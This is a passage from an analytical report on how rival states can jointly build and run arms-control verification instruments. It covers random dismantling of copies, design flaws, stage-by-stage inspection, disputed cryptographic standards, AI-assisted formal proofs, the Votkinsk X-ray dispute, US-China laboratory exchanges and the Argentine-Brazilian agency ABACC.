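To succeed, the host needs the monitor to use an altered copy and also to dismantle two good ones. The copy in use is an altered one three times in ten. Nine copies are then left, seven of them good, so the host succeeds with a probability of

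3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.175

In the other 29 per cent of cases the monitor uses a good copy and finds nothing wrong.

Dismantling may be less reliable than this. Suppose that it reveals only half of all altered copies. When the copy in use is an altered one, the two that the monitor dismantles include no altered copy with a probability of 42/72, one with a probability of 28/72 and two with a probability of 2/72. The monitor overlooks a single altered copy half the time and a pair a quarter of the time, so the host now succeeds with a probability of

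3/10 × (42/72 + 28/72 × 1/2 + 2/72 × 1/4) = 0.235

The host can also choose how many copies to alter.

| Copies altered, out of ten | Monitor catches the host, if dismantling always works | Altered copy in use and undetected | Monitor catches the host, if dismantling works half the time | Altered copy in use and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 53% | 17.5% | 28% | 23.5% |
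| 6 | 87% | 10% | 52% | 31% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% |

A host that wants to get an altered copy into use does best by altering three copies if the laboratory is perfect, and more than three if it is poor. If the laboratory cannot detect a certain kind of alteration, it will miss it in every copy, so taking a second copy apart does not help.

The row for a single altered copy shows a risk that better laboratories cannot remove. If the monitor happens to use that copy, it could dismantle the other nine and find nothing, because they are all unaltered. Only a larger batch reduces this risk, unless the monitor can also examine the copy it used. The host will resist that because the copy has by then measured a warhead, though it might agree to hold back only the module that processed the data, as in the British-Norwegian exercise.

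Repeated inspections make the host much more likely to be caught. If the host alters three copies in every new batch of ten, its chance of passing five inspections undetected is about 2 per cent if dismantling an altered copy always reveals the change, and about 19 per cent if it does so half the time.

In the earlier game comparing tools, the host could expect 3 from complying and 2.6 from cheating against an honest joint tool. Suppose that an altered copy always passes a cheat and that finding one sends both states back to racing. A host that cheats and also alters three copies can then expect 0.533 × 1 + 0.175 × 5 + 0.292 × 2.6, or about 2.2. If dismantling an altered copy reveals the change only half the time, the host can expect about 2.7. Tampering therefore makes cheating less attractive when the monitor has a good laboratory and slightly more attractive when it has a mediocre one,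 but complying is still the better choice in both cases.

These figures are based on the assumption that every alteration is proof of cheating. But a supplier may change a component halfway through a production run, and the monitor will then find differences that have nothing to do with cheating. The parties need to decide beforehand which differences count as evidence of it.

They also need to be able to afford the copies. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes, and that its practicalities are poorly understood. It is feasible to build ten copies of a battery-powered box, but probably not of a room-sized machine like the AVNG.

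### Flaws in every copy

Random selection can find a copy that differs from the agreed design, but it can't expose a flaw in the design itself, because every copy has the flaw and matches the drawings. One side may have added such a flaw deliberately during the joint work, or both may have overlooked it.

Chip designers have the same difficulty. A team including Cambridge researchers has worked on CHERI, a way of building memory protection into processors. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) explains that a security flaw in such an architecture will appear in every conforming chip and quite likely be impossible to fix once the chips are in use.

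Caliptra is a design for a chip's root of trust, the component that checks other software before it runs. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had an AI model review Caliptra's code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found a flaw in the process for updating the built-in software that could let the chip run unverified code. Because the flaw was in the design itself, comparing chips with the design would not have revealed it.

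The same researchers tested how well AI review finds known bugs. Given only the source code, the model Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of 21. When they also gave it the rule the code was supposed to follow, it found 20. Newer models had memorized some of the older bugs during training, so the exact scores are somewhat inflated, but the gap between 11 and 20 is a good reason to write a precise joint specification. Each state could then run its own model on the shared code at home, without asking the other.

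However, the bugs in the test were accidental. Someone who hides a flaw on purpose can first check whether the same models detect it. A state that finds a useful flaw may also keep quiet about it, although under a reciprocal treaty it would then have to rely on the flawed instrument when its turn came to monitor.

### Comparing each stage with the last

Brotz, of Sandia, proposes checking the instrument while the partners are still developing it. They start by agreeing on a complete list of what the instrument may do, and anything not on the list is forbidden.

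To design a circuit board, an engineer turns the requirements into a diagram of the circuit. Software converts the diagram into a netlist, a list of the components and the connections between them. An engineer then works out where everything goes on the board, and a factory makes the board. At each stage, inspectors compare the new output with the previous one, which they already trust. They check that it has all the agreed functions and no others. If it passes, it becomes the reference for the next comparison.

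If the partners already trust one copy of a compiled program, they can compare it bit by bit with the copy in the instrument, and any difference is a failure. Such an exact comparison is impossible when the program changes form, as it does when a compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions. Two compilers can produce different but correct instructions from the same source. Inspectors then have to check whether the two versions do the same thing, which is harder and leaves more room for doubt. Brotz notes that many of the tools for this functional comparison don't yet exist.

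He proposes two measures for evaluating these tools. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the tool accepts, and specificity is the share of altered designs that it rejects. A positive result means that the two versions match, which may confuse readers used to medical tests, where it usually means that something is wrong. A tool with low specificity therefore misses tampering, and one with low sensitivity leads to false accusations.

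To measure sensitivity, the partners run several honest designs through a stage and count how many the tool accepts. To measure specificity, they add or remove functions in a trusted design, produce the next output from the changed version, and compare it with the original. If a tool catches all of 29 varied alterations, the partners can be about 95 per cent confident that it would catch at least nine in ten alterations of the same general kind. They learn much less about kinds that nobody tried, so each state should let the other invent some of the test alterations.

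A chain of comparisons detects alterations only as well as its weakest comparison. Suppose that four of five comparisons have a specificity of 95 per cent and the fifth has one of 60 per cent. A cheat who knows this will make the alteration at the weak stage and go undetected there 40 per cent of the time. Later comparisons will not help, because they take the altered output as their reference. False alarms also add up over the chain. If each of the five comparisons has a sensitivity of 98 per cent, almost one honest instrument in ten will fail at least one of them. Comparing the finished instrument directly with the requirements gives another chance to catch an alteration, but Brotz expects that to be more difficult and less certain.

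He suggests that one organisation develop the instrument while another develops the methods for inspecting it and tests them blind. He thinks countries could divide the work the same way. This would suit rivals well, because the inspecting side would have a strong incentive to search thoroughly. They would have to take turns in each role, or one side would learn all the blind spots.

Most of the difficulty comes from programmable parts. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) suggest letting one party supply the modules that matter most to it, within an architecture that still allows the other party to trust them. Both sides then have fewer parts to examine equally closely, but they must still agree on what may pass between the modules.

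Stage-by-stage comparison can find a function that someone secretly added after the partners agreed on the requirements, but not a mistake in the requirements themselves. If the partners agreed on a mass threshold that is too low, or wrote down a number without asking where it came from, every later stage will reproduce the error.

### The number nobody could explain

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the generator in a 2006 standard, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, had been closely involved in its design. The standard included two fixed values but did not show how they were chosen.

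In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number and a short stretch of the generator's output could predict the rest. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of keeping such a number, and the generator stayed in the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. NIST later dropped the generator from its recommendations, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

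Other people could exploit the design too. In 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of the generator's fixed values. An exact comparison with a trusted copy would have revealed that change, but it could not have shown whether the designer had kept the secret number from the start.

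The NSA had also supplied NIST with unexplained starting numbers for a set of elliptic curves, which now protect many secure internet connections. The curves, which NIST adopted in 2000, aroused the same suspicion, but this time it was probably unfounded. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal Anthropic model traced the numbers for five of the curves to an ordinary random-number function from the 1990s. Someone had started the function with the computer's clock time on dates between May 1997 and April 1998. Anyone can now reproduce the numbers, which leaves much less room for a deliberate weakness. The origin of one other curve's starting number is still unknown, and so is how the NSA chose some related values.

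The NSA mathematician who had supplied the numbers died before the discovery. Inc. Russia reported that NIST had told a researcher it had no documentation, and that the NSA had stopped answering him. A short note in 1997 would have prevented 25 years of suspicion. A reader could not have told from the published standards alone that the curves were probably harmless and the generator was not.

Rivals can avoid both outcomes by choosing such numbers together. Each state secretly picks a random number and sends the other a fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if the number changed. Once each has the other's fingerprint, they reveal the numbers, add them, and use a published formula to derive the value they need from the total. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's.

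### Simon and Speck

In 2013 NSA researchers published Simon and Speck, two cipher families for small devices such as sensors. The United States proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where experts from many countries vote on common standards. Delegates from several countries, including allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Some cited the Snowden documents, and some complained that the designers had explained too little about their choices. The United States withdrew the weakest versions in 2017, but the committee dropped the whole proposal in 2018.

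Cryptographers had studied the ciphers for years without finding a practical attack on the full versions. The ciphers are also simple, which should have made a weakness harder to hide. A different ISO committee accepted both later in 2018 for use in radio tags, so the rejection did not settle whether they were secure.

With Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders found the danger within about a year, but the people who could have withdrawn the standard did not act. A joint project therefore needs a rule, like the ban on black boxes, that blocks approval until every element has been explained. With Simon and Speck, the reviewers had the power to refuse, and they rejected a design in which they had found no serious flaw. They distrusted the designer, so publishing the finished design and inviting everyone to examine it was not enough.

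These two cases support the basic claim that states doubt tools made by others, and strikingly, the doubters included American allies. They are weaker evidence for joint development, since neither involved a design that rivals had made together. Hundreds of academic cryptographers also study a new cipher to advance their careers, but far fewer people will ever examine a warhead detector, so its designers can't count on an outsider to notice what they missed.

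### What machine-checked proofs add

Testing a program shows how it behaves on the inputs someone tried, while a formal proof can cover every input. An engineer describes the program and the computer mathematically, states a property the program should have, and derives it step by step. A small program called a kernel then checks each step.

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the company Theorem, took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries and establish that each will finish normally, without a crash, a memory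 error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines.

Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof, because the proof checker's kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whoever wrote it. Beijing could therefore accept a proof written by an American AI model without trusting the model or the company behind it. Few other kinds of evidence about equipment offer rivals this advantage. If the properties are proved of the compiled code, the rivals also don't have to trust the compiler or make the difficult comparison between source code and machine instructions.

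The two sides do have to trust the kernel. Proof checkers have had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written the kernel of Lean, another proof language, in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Each state could write its own kernel from the published rules and run it on the same proof. Parallel development suits a kernel because it is small and contains no secrets.

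They also have to agree on what to prove. The absence of crashes is useful, because attackers often exploit memory errors, but a program that never crashes can still turn on the wrong lamp. For an instrument with an information barrier, let s be the secret reading and f(s) the agreed yes-or-no answer. Let u stand for everything else that might affect the machine, such as a button, a clock or a radio signal. The monitor wants a proof that

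lamp(s, u) = f(s) for every s and every u

This rules out a hidden switch in the program. The host wants a proof that, for any two readings s and s′ and every u,

if f(s) = f(s′), then output(s, u) = output(s′, u)

Here "output" must include everything an observer could notice, such as how long the measurement took. If two warheads should both get a green light, the monitor must be unable to tell them apart. Authentication and certification of the program thus become two statements that both sides can read before anyone tries to prove them.

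Writing a good specification for a program is now harder than proving that the program meets it. A team at Google DeepMind proved that a compiled version of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal matches its specification, and most of the effort went into specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the team's conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The article adds that the proof would probably not catch extra code, elsewhere in the app, that copied a user's messages. Rivals worry about this kind of hidden function, so their proof has to cover the whole program and everything it sends out.

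A valid proof can also be nearly worthless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write programs in a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a definition in the written specification, and 94.7 per cent did not state any required result. The method they reproduced did not require one, so the experiment is more useful for interpreting the word "verified" than for judging the model's ability. In their own system, every proof referred to the specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of the programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, the checker will accept a program that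 always returns 0.

Software outside the proof can also fail. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes tests of a compression program proven to restore the original when it decompresses a file. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times and found a memory flaw in the runtime, the supporting software that the proof did not cover.

The first tools for verifying AI have similar gaps. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. They proved in Lean that the protocol resists false claims and reveals nothing beyond the claim itself. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so someone has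 to compare them by hand. The program that produces the evidence has no formal proof. This should worry the host more than the monitor, because a fault in that program might leak what the protocol is meant to hide, but should not let a false claim pass if the monitor's own checking program is sound.

Every proof about software also assumes that the computer behaves as described. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that runs one task at a time on a model of the processor, and they don't cover faulty hardware. Engineers can also prove properties of the processor itself. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports a proof that a small open processor design performs the same memory operations as its specification, for any sequence of instructions. In Brotz's terms, this is a functional comparison between a design and its requirements,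 and it leaves almost no doubt about the property it covers.

Even so, the proof covers only the design files. A factory could add a circuit that is not in them, and an inspector might never find it in a modern chip. The monitor still has to choose some copies at random, take them home and open them.

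## Limiting what each side learns from the joint work

Building a tool together means exchanging drawings and software, visiting each other's laboratories and working with the same foreign colleagues for years. Each government may suspect its rival of using the project to collect secrets. An instrument can record more about a missile or warhead than the treaty requires. An information barrier keeps an instrument from revealing too much about a warhead, but it doesn't limit what engineers tell each other. They can pass on know-how that also helps to build weapons or, in the case of AI chips, reveals a manufacturer's trade secrets. People who meet can also say too much, or a foreign intelligence service can recruit them.

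### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

In 1990, a dispute broke out at a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, over an instrument that might reveal too much. The factory had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The SS-25 was essentially a variation of the SS-20, so inspectors at the gate could not be sure which missile was inside a closed canister. They were allowed to open eight randomly chosen canisters a year. For the rest, the United States built a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage as the railcar moved through it.

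The neutron detector used at missile bases needed much less information, because inspectors only compared its readings with benchmark measurements from 1989, as *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains. But the missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads, so the detector would have had nothing to measure there.

Moscow wanted the CargoScan X-ray system to image only as much of the SS-25 missile as was needed to establish its dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). The SS-25 was a modern weapon, and an X-ray that shows the width of a rocket stage may also show how the stage is made. Soviet officials also questioned the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the radiation safety rules.

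The two governments had signed detailed rules for the scanner in December 1989. The Americans declared it ready early in 1990, but the Soviet side objected that some technical details did not match the rules. Lifflander (2015) calls the dispute that followed the "Votkinsk missile crisis". On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviet side refused to let it through the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments conferred. On 9 March Soviet officials took the missile away, and two more missiles left without an X-ray. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart.

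Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures. The machine could still make the measurements the treaty allowed, and it was scanning railcars by the end of March. Soviet officials may have been stalling, but they accepted the machine within weeks, once the experts dealt with their objections. If Soviet engineers had helped to build and test CargoScan, they could have raised those objections before any missile was waiting at the gate.

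The inspecting state's technology can leak too. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the neutron detector needed approval from American export-control authorities as well as from Moscow. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured vehicles and fed the results to a computer. Soviet inspectors at the corresponding American factory had four cameras and measured vehicles with a striped pole. A state that brings advanced equipment to its rival's territory risks revealing how that equipment works, a risk that is much smaller with simple tools like the pole.

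Personal contact was harder to control. The 30 or so Americans at Votkinsk lived in a compound of about a hectare, had to ask a day in advance to leave it, and always had an escort. Even so, The Moscow Times (2012) reported lasting friendships and some marriages. The Soviet Defence Ministry had hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at the site. Counterintelligence officers have to treat marriages like these as a risk even if neither spouse passes on a secret.

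### American and Chinese laboratories

The first clear intelligence gain from contact between the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories went to the United States. The contact began soon after the two countries established full diplomatic relations in 1979. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and took rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that five more Americans went there in 1990, three of whom worked in intelligence analysis. According to AFSA, the association of American diplomats, what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

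A more formal programme began in 1994, when Washington wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests and suspected it of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. The approved topics included the protection of nuclear material, export controls and ways to monitor a test ban. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, describes joint development of technology as one of the programme's aims. At its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Each country paid its own costs.

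Its main project was a July 1998 demonstration of how to protect and track nuclear material, held in a vault-like room at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing. China provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The United States provided sensors, a computer that controlled entry and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries worked out the specifications together and published a guide in English and Chinese. The partners wanted this know-how to spread, because better locks and records in China would make theft less likely. Neither side had to measure the other's secret items, so the project was an easier case than a shared warhead detector.

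In 1996 the Americans proposed something that looked even more harmless, a joint analysis of seismic waves from mining in both countries to help tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal the yields of past explosions. Its concern was reasonable, because data about a quarry can help seismologists calibrate their estimates of those yields.

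### The charges in the Cox Report

In January 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, finished a secret report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. A public version followed in May. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on American warheads, including the W-88, the most modern in the arsenal. It also charged that Chinese scientists had used meetings between laboratories to draw out secrets, by showing that they already knew part of an answer so that an American would supply the rest.

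The committee publicly described one such case. An American was lecturing in China as part of a laboratory exchange when Chinese scientists pressed him to help with a problem related to nuclear weapons. He knew which information was secret, so he offered an analogy instead of an answer, but saw at once that they had understood too much. The committee also cited Peter Lee, a physicist who admitted giving Chinese scientists classified information about laser experiments during a visit in 1985. The Clinton administration kept the other examples secret, so outsiders cannot judge them.

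There is good evidence that China obtained American secrets by espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that the stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed that assessment and thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

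The evidence that the laboratory programme carried those secrets is much weaker. The Chinese document that alerted the CIA to the W-88 leak dated from 1988, and investigators suspected that the information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, before the programme began in the 1990s. They concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. By 2000 the search had largely moved from the laboratories to the Pentagon and its contractors. Peter Lee's 1985 disclosure also predated the programme.

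The committee had little time for these questions, since it held its two hearings on the W-88 in the last two months of its work. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* describes that part of the record as much thinner than the part on satellites and rockets. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, counted only 35 pages on nuclear weapons out of some 900. They also objected that the committee had ignored the precautions at the laboratories. Chinese visitors had escorts and stayed out of secret areas, apart from courtesy calls at the director's office. American travellers attended security briefings before each trip and reported back afterwards. Their delegations brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese.

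Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on these precautions, worked on the programme, and Hecker directed Los Alamos when it began, so both had reason to defend it. But the committee offered no public evidence that the 1990s programme had leaked a weapons secret. The case of the scientist with the analogy does show that a person can leak a secret even when he knows exactly what he must not reveal.

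Hecker thinks the accusers misjudged what China wanted, and that Chinese scientists cared more about how American laboratories trained people and did research than about the details of a particular warhead. CAEP later rebuilt itself as a modern scientific laboratory, with its own graduate school and computer models checked against experiments. Classification rules do little to prevent this kind of learning, because much of what a visitor learns about running a good laboratory is not secret. But the exchanges were only one source of this knowledge, since many Chinese scientists had studied at American universities and CAEP kept improving for decades after the exchanges ended.

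American visitors sometimes learned less than they thought. In October 1994 Hecker's delegation spent several days with CAEP's leaders in Mianyang, in south-western China, and came away impressed by their openness. CAEP exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, which Hecker did not know at the time.

### How the programme ended

China began canceling joint activities in February 1999, starting with work on monitoring the test ban. A Chinese arms-control official withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought his presence would inflame American opinion.

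Hecker tried to restart the work in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, asked for an American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". His reasons were partly personal. Many Chinese had come to believe the Cox Report, and even friends and relatives of the scientists who had built the country's weapons suspected them of copying. Officials in the Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Lora Saalman, a specialist on China, still saw "longstanding reluctance on the Chinese side".

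Work with China's civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. But the laboratories had lost direct contact with the weapons scientists whose work had originally worried US officials.

### Why cooperation with Russia lasted longer

American and Russian weapons laboratories began a regular programme in 1992, which grew out of contacts their scientists had made during the 1988 test explosions and lasted about two decades. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had huge stocks of nuclear material and too little money to guard them or to pay its scientists. The US government feared theft more than giving away some know-how, so it paid for much of the work, including the AVNG. No comparable emergency prompted the China programme, which sent no money to Chinese laboratories.

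The United States and Russia were also closer to equals than the United States and China. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. American officials could assume that Russia already knew most of what it might learn from a visit. The programme with Russia also gave scientists more freedom and included basic research, which Hecker thinks built the trust they needed for sensitive topics. Officials from six American government bodies supervised the programme with China, which the State Department initially limited to arms control and the protection of nuclear material.

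Unequal knowledge does not fully explain the difference. Hecker found that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began to cooperate in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, although China had also started far behind Russia. Their exchanges dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons. American contacts with China had also flourished in the 1980s, when both governments saw the Soviet Union as the main threat. A government seems to tolerate leaks to a weaker partner when it sees that partner as a friend, or when it fears something else more. Neither condition is likely to hold between two states that need a verification agreement because they are racing each other.

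### Remedies and their costs

The partners can do some of the work on harmless objects, keep weapons scientists away from it, publish the design or restrict what they discuss. None of these precautions prevents every kind of leak.

| Remedy | Secrets of the measured item | Know-how | Contact between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified stand-in objects | Safe while the partners use stand-ins | Little effect | Little effect |
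| Staff separated from weapons work | No effect on the instrument | Protects weapons know-how | Leaves much less to give away |
| Public design, secret test content | Safe if few results come out | Leaves nothing in the design to steal | Little effect |
| Limits on topics | No effect on the instrument | Protects excluded subjects | Works only if people obey |

Stand-ins for warheads are useful early on, but a realistic one can itself be secret. In 1991 Los Alamos had simulated warheads that resembled real ones in shape, density and radiation, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. They suited American engineers testing their own instruments, but a foreign partner who measured one could learn about the real warhead. A cruder object, such as a plain ball of plutonium, is safe to share but leaves more doubt about whether an instrument will work on a warhead. The partners can share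 crude objects, and each can then test the instrument on more realistic ones at home.

Keeping weapons scientists out of the joint meetings is the best protection against a careless remark, because the people who attend can't reveal what they don't know. But it also excludes the people who know best which measurements are dangerous and how a cheat might build a decoy. The separation also limits what the partners learn about each other. When American laboratories switched to working with civilian Chinese institutes, they could no longer tell how many of the improvements had reached the military sites. A compromise is to let weapons scientists review the design at home and send their objections through colleagues who attend the meetings.

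With a public design, visitors have no reason to steal the drawings. But neither state can publish technology that it wants to keep from its rival, so the design may have to use older or simpler parts. The secret test content can still leak through the results. Suppose a state tests the tool on a secret plutonium item that weighs somewhere between 0 and 8 kg, and reports only whether the mass is above a threshold. If its partner can choose a new threshold after each answer, every answer halves the range, and five answers narrow it to

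8 / 2⁵ = 0.25 kg

The partners should therefore fix the thresholds and the number of reported results before testing starts.

Limits on topics are easy to write down, but applying them can block useful contacts and work. Hecker complains that the approved list kept his laboratory from following up the scientific contacts it had made in 1994, and that the laboratory lost its close ties with CAEP's weapons researchers as a result. Broad limits can also exclude work that would make both countries safer. Chinese specialists had asked Agnew for help with electronic locks that prevent an unauthorised person from setting off a nuclear weapon, but American officials refused because they thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. A short list of forbidden subjects, such as warhead dimensions, would give engineers more freedom than a short list of permitted ones, but would leave more to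 their judgement in conversation.

An accusation can end a project even if these precautions work. The Select Committee complained, with some justification, that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of laboratory exchanges against the benefits. Los Alamos listed the benefits, risks and precautions for each proposed topic in 2004, five years after the programme collapsed. Two rivals would do better to make such a list before their first meeting, show it to sceptical legislators, and agree on who will investigate a suspected leak while the rest of the work continues.

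## Running a shared system and planning for its end

A joint instrument may have to work for decades, through changes of government and unrelated disputes. Before the partners switch it on, they need to agree who keeps its data, who may turn it off, who repairs it, and what happens if a result looks wrong or a partner withdraws. If one state can make these decisions alone, it can undo much of what the joint design achieved.

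| Decision | Risk if the host decides alone | Risk if the monitor decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Storing data | The host alters or deletes a record | The monitor searches old records for military secrets |
| Switching off | The host cheats during an outage | The instrument records something outside the agreement |
| Repairs and upgrades | The host fits a rigged part | The monitor fits a more powerful sensor |
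| Anomalies | The host explains away every one | The monitor calls every fault a violation |
| Equipment left at the end | The host uses it to practise evasion | The monitor takes home a machine that has measured secrets |

The host can always switch the instrument off because it controls the electricity. An instrument that works 98 per cent of the time may be much less than 98 per cent as good as one that never stops, because a cheating host can choose when the outages happen. In the worked game about choosing a tool, a cheat had to face at least an even chance of detection. If the host can time an outage, satellites, spies and other instruments must provide that chance on their own. The partners can make outages less useful to a cheat by agreeing that the host will move nothing until the signal returns, and that the monitor may visit if it doesn't return within a day or two.

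### How Argentina and Brazil check each other

The best example of a lasting joint system is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and put all their nuclear material under a common accounting system, which ABACC runs.

Each plant reports what enters and leaves, and regularly lists what it physically holds. Inspectors check the lists by counting, weighing and sampling. They then work out how much material is unaccounted for:

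missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but inspectors find 518 kg. If the measurements have a standard error of 1.5 kg, a plant that diverts nothing will still show a gap of 2 kg or more, in either direction, nearly one year in five. But if inspectors find 2 kg too little every year for five years, the shortfall totals 10 kg. Assuming independent errors, the standard error of that total is only about 3.4 kg, so chance is a poor explanation. Neither country could detect this pattern if the other controlled the old records.

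Two Argentines and two Brazilians sit on the commission that governs ABACC. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the secretariat has six officials from each country, and the top two swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. The two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations explain in a letter, *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025), that an Argentine and a Brazilian jointly lead each technical section.

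At the end of 2024, ABACC could call on 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors, who work most of the time in their own country's nuclear industry. It sends the Brazilians to Argentine sites and the Argentines to Brazilian ones, so each country gets first-hand evidence from people who know how such plants work. However, an inspector might go easy on a plant whose staff could soon inspect his own.

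In 2024 ABACC's inspectors carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check the design of facilities. The inspections took 543 inspector-days, about what two or three people work in a year. Brazil had half as many sites as Argentina but accounted for 387 of those days, partly because inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power plant almost continuously while it moved spent fuel into dry storage. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections.

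ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries at the end of 2024. At some power plants, the equipment sends data on its condition to headquarters, so technicians can often fix a fault before inspectors lose track of any material.

New methods can take years to introduce in a shared system. ABACC developed a way of sampling uranium gas by trapping it in alumina pellets, which is cheaper and less intrusive than the usual technique. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, says ABACC presented the method to an international meeting in 2015. Laboratories in five countries and at the IAEA validated it, and inspectors first used it routinely in 2024. Rivals who share an instrument should expect upgrades to take years too, because both have to approve every change.

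### The outside check

Two partners might agree to overlook each other's violations, or be suspected of it. Argentina and Brazil guarded against this by bringing in the IAEA through a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994. Under the agreement, the IAEA takes its own measurements to check ABACC's findings (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). The two agencies share equipment and often inspect together, but they reach separate conclusions.

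ABACC receives the accounts from the national authorities and passes them to the IAEA, which may not share them with other states. If a design is especially sensitive, a country can ask the IAEA to study it on site without taking a copy. Plants must keep their records for at least five years.

ABACC's commission reports any anomaly to the two governments, but it has two members from each country and can split evenly. The four-party agreement provides for a tribunal of five arbitrators. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC together choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four choose the fifth. This suits a dispute between the two countries and the IAEA, but not one between Argentina and Brazil, because they choose their arbitrators together. The IAEA's governing board can demand urgent action while a dispute is still going on. This rule would be useful in any joint system, because a host could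 otherwise start a dispute to gain time.

### The dispute over Brazil's centrifuges

The hardest public test of these arrangements came in 2004 at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil was opening a uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and they can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how a plant connects them. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges and the pipes between them, but Brazil wanted to hide the centrifuges because it believed their magnetic bearings gave it a commercial advantage.

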